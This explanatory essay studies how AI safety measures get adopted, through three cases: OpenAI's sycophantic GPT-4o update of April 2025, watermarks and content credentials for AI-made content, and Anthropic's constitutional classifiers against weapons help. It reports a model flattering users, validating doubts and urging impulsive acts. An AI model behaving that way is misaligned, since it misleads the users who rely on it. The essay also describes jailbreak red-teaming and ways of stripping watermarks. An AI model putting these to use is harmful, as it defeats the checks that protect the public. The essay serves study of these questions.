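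Microsoft also repairs its own code, and by May it expected the number of new patches it releases to keep growing for some time, according to Anthropic. Microsoft can assign engineers to a flaw as soon as it confirms one, so it doesn't have to persuade a volunteer that the report is worth reading. It also suffers some of the harm if it leaves the flaw open. But an outsider can't calculate a break-even point for the company from the number of patches without also knowing how many known flaws it had not yet fixed. Microsoft's customers also still have to install the patches.

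## Tests for flattery that were not part of the release decision: GPT-4o in April 2025

An AI company that tests its own model also decides whether to release it, so it can act on a bad result without waiting for a volunteer. Researchers had been publishing tests for flattery since 2022. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily.

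Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer because the user objects, praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or encourage a bad decision. A test for one of these behaviors can easily miss the others.

### What researchers could already measure

Perez and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, wrote questions in which a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's view on politics, philosophy or language research. The questions have no correct answers, so the score is how often the model agrees with the user. Larger models agreed more often. Training on human ratings did not eliminate this tendency and sometimes strengthened it.

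Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that sycophancy also increased with model size in Google's PaLM models. They also tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum, but the models tended to agree when the prompt included a user who believed it. As a partial remedy, Wei and colleagues trained the models further on true and false statements, paired with user opinions that had no bearing on which were true. The models then sided with the user 5–10% less often on the opinion questions, and the larger ones went back to rejecting the false sums. The extra training took at most six hours, and the code is public.

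In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta four tests that were closer to ordinary use.

| Test | What the user does | One result |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | Asks for comments on a poem, argument or solution, and says they like or dislike it | Comments were more positive when the user liked the text |
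| **Are you sure?** | Challenges a correct answer | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| **Answer** | Suggests a wrong answer, adding that they are "really not sure" | Accuracy fell by up to 27% |
| **Mimicry** | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, though they knew the real poet |

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature shifted the chance by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful responses. So by late 2023 developers could download the tests and read published evidence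 that training on people's approval carries some risk of flattery.

### The update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains and reviews its updates.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI rates the model's responses and makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal,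 which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

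The A/B test could not have exposed flattery as a problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being flattered. The ratings were also used in training, so a version that had learned to please users would likely get good ones.

By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In either account, the people deciding on the release had a warning from experienced staff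 and good numbers from users, and they gave the numbers more weight. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. ChatGPT told people they were geniuses, and it told someone who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

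That previous version, called GG, dated from late March and also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway to keep the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Between a published test and a stopped release

OpenAI states that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, though it did have a written policy against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on the subject. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on a test was under way.

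A test has to pass through four stages before it can change a release.

| What is needed | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| **A published test** | Available, with public code |
| **A version fitted to the company's release process** | In development, not in use |
| **A named person who must look at the result** | A team judged general behaviour, but OpenAI describes nobody with the job of checking for sycophancy |
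| **A rule that a bad result stops the release** | Absent for this kind of behaviour |

The published sycophancy test had no effect on this release by itself, and a version adapted for OpenAI's use might not have done much either. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Treated the same way, a sycophancy score would have been one poor result among several good ones, and it might have gone unread if nobody was required to look at it. Testers did raise a concern, but without a rule requiring OpenAI to act on it, the release went ahead. A rule alone would never have been triggered without a test or people looking for the problem.

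However, two of the four pieces, the testers and the automated test, are partly substitutes because both do the job of noticing the problem. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the testers would catch a sycophantic update half the time and a fitted test would independently catch it 60% of the time. Suppose also that a warning would stop a bad release one time in ten without a rule and every time with one.

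| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers only** | 5% stopped | 50% stopped |
| **Testers and test** | 8% stopped | 80% stopped |

The test adds 3 percentage points without the rule and 30 with it, so the two are strong complements. But they don't create a complementarity trap, because the rule is well worth having even without the test. Testers already had doubts about the update in April 2025, and a rule requiring that those doubts be given serious weight could have stopped it without any new research.

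However, a rule that stops a launch whenever somebody finds the model slightly off would also stop some good launches, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. These false alarms give managers reason to resist such a rule. They would accept it more readily if a test could distinguish a real problem from a matter of taste, so better measurement can make a rule easier to adopt.

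### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. If kept, these promises would supply both the fitted test and the rule. OpenAI also planned an extra testing phase with volunteer users.

The test appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the company's next main model. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages resembling real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

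These are large falls, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model trained against a grader learns to avoid what the grader detects, which may not include everything a user would call flattery. If the test used the same grader as the training, or a similar one, it would overstate the improvement. Outside evidence gives some support for an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

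OpenAI also moved related tests into its release process. In May 2025 it was researching emotional reliance on the chatbot, but its deployment checks did not cover it. By October it had built an evaluation set for emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of it in long conversations with simulated users. The card also describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. Later in the month the card was published, the company shelved a planned release after alignment tests.

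Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. At every release, a company has to act on its sycophancy test results even when they conflict with targets like this one.

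### Who else publishes results, and with whose tools

Anthropic also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. It tested them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds many simulated conversations with the model being tested and another grades the transcripts. Anthropic has looked at real conversations too, in which people ask Claude for personal guidance. In a May 2026 passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, it reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions.

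Any developer can run Petri, but its availability is weak evidence that others do, as the benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed knew from experience. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint evaluation of their public models that included sycophancy, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI also used an outside test for GPT-6 Astra, running 1,810 attacks from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan to see whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack the model. For deception, though, the Astra card describes evaluations that OpenAI developed itself. None of this establishes that another company has made Petri part of its release process.

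It is hard to say whether sycophancy has fallen across the industry, because each company uses its own scale. It fell by both companies' own measures, but outside researchers keep finding plenty of it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a user's simple statement of a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Every version that had gone through the later stages sometimes abandoned its answer when the user objected. These experiments show that the problem persists, but they used different questions and mostly different models, so they don't show whether it is growing or shrinking.

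### Would the older tests have caught it?

Perhaps OpenAI lacked a good enough test rather than the will to use one. Adler, who had led its testing for dangerous capabilities, raised the question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), a few days after the second account. He wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had sycophancy tests, but wondered what they would have shown. He then ran some and called the results "extremely weird".

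There are good reasons to doubt the older tests. Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary runs, so a company relying on that kind of multiple-choice question in 2023 might have concluded that its model wasn't sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues' free-form tests did find sycophancy in commercial assistants a few months later. But their feedback score is the difference between how the model treats work the user likes and work the user dislikes, so a model that calls every poem brilliant would score zero. HH's praise for the soggy cereal cafe looks much more like this indiscriminate flattery.

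HH also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which a quiz about facts does not measure. Most tests for this came after the GPT-4o episode. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford then built a benchmark called ELEPHANT and found sycophancy in every model they tried, VentureBeat reported. A related test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across 4,000 posts, AI models sided with the user in 42% of the cases where human readers had judged the behaviour inappropriate, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*.

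OpenAI's human testers had worried mainly about tone and style, and later work suggests that even they may have been looking at the wrong thing. According to Fortune (2026), Cinoo Lee, a co-author of a study in *Science* on sycophantic advice, told reporters that making the wording more neutral while keeping the content the same "made no difference". The effect depended on what the AI told people about their actions.

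Research is still changing our understanding of what a test should measure. Yao and colleagues found that models defer to a claim in the prompt before any training on human preferences, but mostly learn to back down under objection in the later stages. Because these are separate behaviours, a single score could improve even as one of them got worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the suspected cause and finds that the responses people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, often in cases where agreement is appropriate. A good test therefore has to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, or it will penalise a model for correctly telling users they are right.

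It is therefore plausible that a 2023 test, run unchanged, would have passed HH. This is a weaker defence of the decision to release, because the behaviour was obvious enough that staff noticed it before launch and users noticed it within a day or so. OpenAI had a working test of its own about three months after the rollback, which suggests that the obstacle was a lack of time and priority more than a missing scientific idea. Adapting the test to real conversations was still research, even if it took place inside a company and served a release decision.

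OpenAI could settle much of this by running Sharma and colleagues' public code on HH and GG, the version HH replaced. If HH did no worse than GG, the older tests were too crude to detect the flattery. If HH did clearly worse, the testers could have supported their doubts with a score from a free 2023 test.

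## Marks on AI-made content that few could read: watermarks and content credentials

OpenAI could have stopped its flattering update on its own, because it built, tested and released the model itself. Marks on AI-made content depend on more than one company. A person watching a fake video on TikTok learns that it is fake only if the company behind the AI model marked the file, TikTok kept or read the mark, and either TikTok shows a label or the viewer has a tool that can read the mark.

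### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" would fit, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark puts a hidden pattern into many such choices.

InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) gives the easiest version to follow. Software combines a secret key with the last few words to sort the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sorting looks random and changes with every new word. The software then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Anyone with the key can later rebuild the lists and count the green words in a passage.

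Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all words are green by chance and the watermark's push toward green words raises this to 61%. Unmarked 200-word passages would average about 100 green words, and a detector that flags passages with 117 or more would wrongly flag about 1% of them. It would catch almost 80% of marked passages, which average 122 green words. At a similar false-alarm rate, it would catch only about a fifth of marked 50-word passages, because there are fewer words to count.

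Editing weakens the watermark more than the share of replaced words suggests. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 words with words of random colour, the replacements alone lower the average to 116.5, and the detector catches about half of such texts. But each replacement also scrambles the lists for the next few words. If the lists depend on the previous two words, only 42% of the words still carry the signal (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the detector catches about 15% of the texts.

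Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses the key differently. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the last few words replace the random number, so the model is no more likely to write "grey" overall than before. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. InfoQ attributes the green-list method to Claude, but Anthropic's own account is the better authority. Every such method needs a real choice between words, and after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word fits. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer choices, so they carry weaker marks.

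### How signed credentials work

Images and video can also carry a written record. In 2021 six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, joined to develop Content Credentials, a standard that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard attaches to each file a record of what made it, signed with a cryptographic key. Software can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record. An editing program can add its own entry, so when a user of OpenAI's image tool put a Santa hat on a generated caterpillar, the credentials listed the edit too.

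The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't stop people from deleting it. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and changing the file format or uploading the file to a social platform may remove it. OpenAI therefore began adding Google's SynthID, which hides a signal in the pixels, to images in May 2026, as *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains.

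Although OpenAI describes watermarks and content credentials as reinforcing each other, they are substitutes, in the sense used here, as evidence of where a picture came from, because each matters most when the other is gone. If credentials survived 30% of uploads and watermarks 80%, independently, at least one would survive 86% of the time, so adding credentials to the watermark would gain 6 percentage points rather than 30. The complementarity is between either mark and somebody who reads it.

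### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been discussing a text watermark for about two years and that one had been ready for about a year. According to a summary by The Decoder (2024), releasing it was just a matter of pressing a button. Internal documents put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9%, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* repeats the figure. That figure means little without the passage length and false-alarm rate.

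In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one, according to the Journal's story (quoted in Willison 2024). But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly a third said that a text detector would put them off. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking.

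The two surveys suggest a conflict of interest more than a coordination failure. Teachers and readers would have gained from the watermark, while OpenAI would have lost customers to rivals that did not mark their text. Handing out detectors would not have helped, because the users who objected did not want their text to be detected. Marks and detectors are complements for the public, but when a company's users don't want to be caught, each detector in circulation increases the business it loses by marking its text.

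OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing. But OpenAI said bad actors could trivially defeat it by running the text through a translation system or another AI model, or by having ChatGPT insert a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters.

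The company also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, particularly those whose first language is not English. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it would therefore hand in marked text, just like a student who asked Claude for the whole essay. Lightly proofread text would carry little or no mark. A teacher who treats every detection as cheating would unfairly punish the student who wrote the essay in Portuguese, and a more accurate detector would make this worse.

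A third concern was false alarms, since even a low rate produces many across a large volume of text. OpenAI said it was prioritizing images and audio, where it saw greater risks.

### What OpenAI released in 2026

On 5 October 2026, more than two years after the Journal's report, OpenAI announced that it would mark text after all. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the European Union, and that businesses anywhere can opt in if they use OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

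OpenAI's text watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI still says textGrain matched or exceeded other methods, including SynthID for text.

At these rates, the share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how many students use AI. Suppose 10,000 students each write a 200-token answer and 1,000 of them copy it from ChatGPT. The detector flags 800 of the copied answers and 90 of the 9,000 honest ones, so about one flagged student in ten is innocent. If the 1,000 who copied each change a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 170 of them and the same 90 honest students. More than a third of those flagged are innocent, which is far too many to justify punishing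 anyone on this evidence alone.

### Google's trial in Gemini

Google DeepMind took a different course with SynthID-Text, publishing the method in *Nature* in 2024 and releasing code that others could use at the same time. It had also tested the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked text. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

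The trial resolves the worry that marking makes the text worse. But thumbs-up ratings measure whether people like an answer, not whether they mind that someone can trace it to an AI. Google's result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's survey, in which a third of ChatGPT users disliked the idea of a detector.

Publication helped adoption elsewhere. Anthropic built its text watermark on Google's paper, and OpenAI uses SynthID for images and, since July 2026, for audio. OpenAI's own text method stayed inside the company during the years it was supposedly ready, so nobody else could use or test it.

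### What happened to marked files on social platforms

Several audits have posted marked files on platforms and counted how many were labeled. In the simplest, described in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video is a small sample, but several of these platforms belonged to companies on the C2PA's steering committee.

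The news site Indicator ran a larger audit in October 2025, covering 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

The most detailed audit is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 the team made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them from new accounts on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

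| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instagram** | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| **TikTok** | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| **YouTube** | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| **X** | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| **LinkedIn, Pinterest** | 67% each | Not tested |

The two audits used different files, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI tools, the same three sources as in March. Five files is a small sample, and Indicator found that even the device used for uploading could affect the result, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

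The September figures also help show whether adding marks or reading them is the weaker step. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a signal that software could read, and the other two had only a visible logo. Platforms labelled 34 (65%) of the 52 uploads that had a readable signal and 2 of the other 7. If the makers had put a readable signal in every file and platforms had still labelled 65% of them, there would have been about 39 labels instead of 36. If platforms had labelled every upload that already had a readable signal, plus the same 2 others, there would have been 54. For content from popular tools, another unit of effort on reading marks would do far more than another unit on adding them.

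Part of the failure is that platforms check different metadata fields. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, Meta's AI tool noted the origin of its images in a field that Instagram reads, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field. Everyone could gain from agreeing on which fields to check, so this part is a coordination failure, and probably an easy one to fix.

The rest looks more like a matter of low priority. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, made the same point to Indicator, and IPTC's managing director said platforms had the talent to adopt the C2PA standard "tomorrow". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI was more cautious and asked companies to name any genuine technical obstacles. Platforms also have a commercial reason to hold back, since some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues find that people engage less with posts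 labelled as AI.

Platforms label AI-made content less often in ordinary posts than in test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 real posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts they found with search words like "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Some creators may have removed the marks or used tools that add none, and fakes often lose their credentials when someone downloads them from one platform and posts them on another.

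### What the law changed

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Under the timetable as amended in 2026, the duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose them visibly, though people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

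On 10 June the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the code will probably become an important reference point for showing that a company has met the duty. According to Anthropic, it has about 190 signatories.

The Act has had a clear effect on text. Anthropic says it is watermarking Claude's text to comply with the Act, and it does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU but not elsewhere. The technology and the ways of evading it are the same in both places, so the law is by far the best explanation for the difference. The law also weakens the commercial objection, since users in the EU can't avoid the mark by switching to another provider that obeys the same rule.

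The law's effect is less clear for images. OpenAI had been adding credentials since 2024, and most of the platforms Indicator tested were already labelling more by March 2026, before the duty began. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May. The September audit came seven weeks after the duty took effect but before the end of the grace period, so it cannot show what full compliance would achieve.

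The Act's marking duty also falls on AI providers, not on platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it lists prominent labels only as one possible measure. In the game with two funders, forcing one side to act was enough because the other side then gained by acting too. A platform that loses engagement when it labels a post does not gain by labeling, even if AI providers mark their content. A California law signed in 2025 goes further than the EU rules by requiring large platforms to make a file's information about its AI origin conspicuously available.

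The marking duty also does not give readers a detector. OpenAI is giving researchers first access to its text detector. Anthropic has opened its own to selected users, including businesses that must check their Claude output, and plans to widen access. Each detector recognises only marks it has the key for, so a teacher with a suspicious essay would need a detector from every company whose model the student might have used.

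Public checking is further along for images. Since May, anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for both credentials and SynthID marks. But when Indicator looked for detectors in August 2026, it found them for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Was it sensible to ignore marks that people can remove?

If anyone can remove a mark in a minute, perhaps OpenAI was right not to release its watermark, and platforms were right to have their engineers work on other things. Both would then have neglected marks because the technology was weak, rather than because the other side hadn't done its part.

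For text, this argument is largely persuasive when the reader wants to judge a single document. Changing a quarter of the words defeats OpenAI's detector in most short passages, and another AI model can do the rewriting. InfoQ reports that a free tool for removing marks gained thousands of followers on the software site GitHub in less than a day. People who download and run open-weight models control how the words are chosen, so they can leave the watermark out. A student who means to cheat or a patient propagandist will evade the detector, while it will catch careless users and honest ones who had no reason to hide anything.

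Text marks are more useful for counting. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 product reviews of 200 tokens each and the detector flags 1,680. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, that implies about 2,000 marked reviews, even though the researcher can't be sure about any single one. Editing would lower the estimate, so 2,000 would be a minimum. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also see value in marks for studying how AI content spreads, but warn that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade them. Only a few researchers need a detector for this kind of counting, so OpenAI could have supported it in 2023 without giving one to every teacher, though marking its text would still have risked putting off some users.

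The objection is weaker for images because, although credentials are easy to strip, a signal in the pixels is more durable. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's tool, Gemini still recognised all five as AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most marks disappeared when platforms processed uploads, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect survived. Indicator managed to fool detectors, however, which shows that a determined person can often beat these signals too.

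The files in the upload audits reached the platforms with their marks intact, yet the platforms left between a third and seven-eighths of them unlabelled, depending on the audit. A watermark that was harder to remove would not have helped if a platform did not look for it.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If that effect is strong, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes could leave viewers worse off than one that labels none, and labelling would help only at high coverage. This risk would be a reason for a platform to delay labelling only if high coverage were out of reach, and Instagram went from labelling 14% of test uploads to 82% in six months.

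## Classifiers built to meet a company's own commitment

The companies that marked AI-made images could not make platforms read the marks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a new safeguard against helping people make weapons. It needed nobody else's cooperation, because its own researchers had built the safeguard and its policy called for one.

### What the policy required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a voluntary commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It described dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and set out the protections a model needed once it reached each one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how Anthropic applied the policy to Claude Opus 4.

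A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy then required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had two parts. The deployment standard required the released model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It listed seven criteria, including several layers of defence, adversarial testing and prompt repair of any weakness, but didn't name a technique. The security standard required Anthropic to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft by most attackers. The two parts are complements, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters around it.

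According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy also required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Unresolved doubt about weapons was therefore a reason to add safeguards. By contrast, a month earlier OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update even though its testers felt that it was slightly off.

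### How the classifiers work

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because people find jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get around the training. A universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks with separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. They did this work under the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote.

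They began by writing a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and software translated and rephrased them for variety. The researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. To cover a new danger, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples.

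Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the total could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report had seemed to, but this was due to a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. The most successful participant got six answers at full detail across all attempts.

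A defence that fails six times out of ten can still help, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of model only as an illustration. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker may already know some of them.

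### Making the safeguard affordable

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold a model that used it. The researchers then lengthened the list of permitted content, adjusted the classifiers' threshold for blocking, and built them from a smaller model. The paper reports on three systems, which are easy to confuse.

| Version | Requests refused | How the researchers tested it |
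|---|---|---|
| **Prototype, all four kinds of weapon** | About 44% of traffic | People attacked it for thousands of hours |
| **Improved version, same weapons** | About 1.7% of traffic, wrongly | On a sample of those people's earlier attacks |
| **Improved version, chemical weapons only** | 0.38 percentage points more than with no classifiers | On automated attacks |

With the chemical weapons version, the model blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemistry students more than most users. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

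The paper therefore doesn't show that one system was both practical to deploy and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack. People attacked a version that was too restrictive to sell, and the practical version faced only automated attacks.

Sharma and colleagues considered a 23.7% overhead practical, but Anthropic researchers later wrote that the costs had limited the system's use. They presented a successor that resisted attacks better, cost far less to run and refused fewer harmless requests.

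### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3 protections. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare the protections for its next leading model whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected the first version to need revision.

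Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and it announced the protections on 22 May, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

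Anthropic described the classifiers as "central" to its deployment protections. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon. Slower monitoring systems looked for misuse that the classifiers had missed, and outside testers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work. Testing before the launch found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had found remedies for them.

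People do seem to attempt this kind of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts for activity that could support biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The number of blocked accounts does not show how many attempts succeeded.

### Would Anthropic have used the classifiers without the policy?

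The policy gave the researchers a requirement and, in effect, a deadline. It named no date, but the protections had to be ready by the release of the first model that might be over the threshold. The policy also affected staffing. The security standard set an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and the figure was 5.2% when Claude Opus 4 came out.

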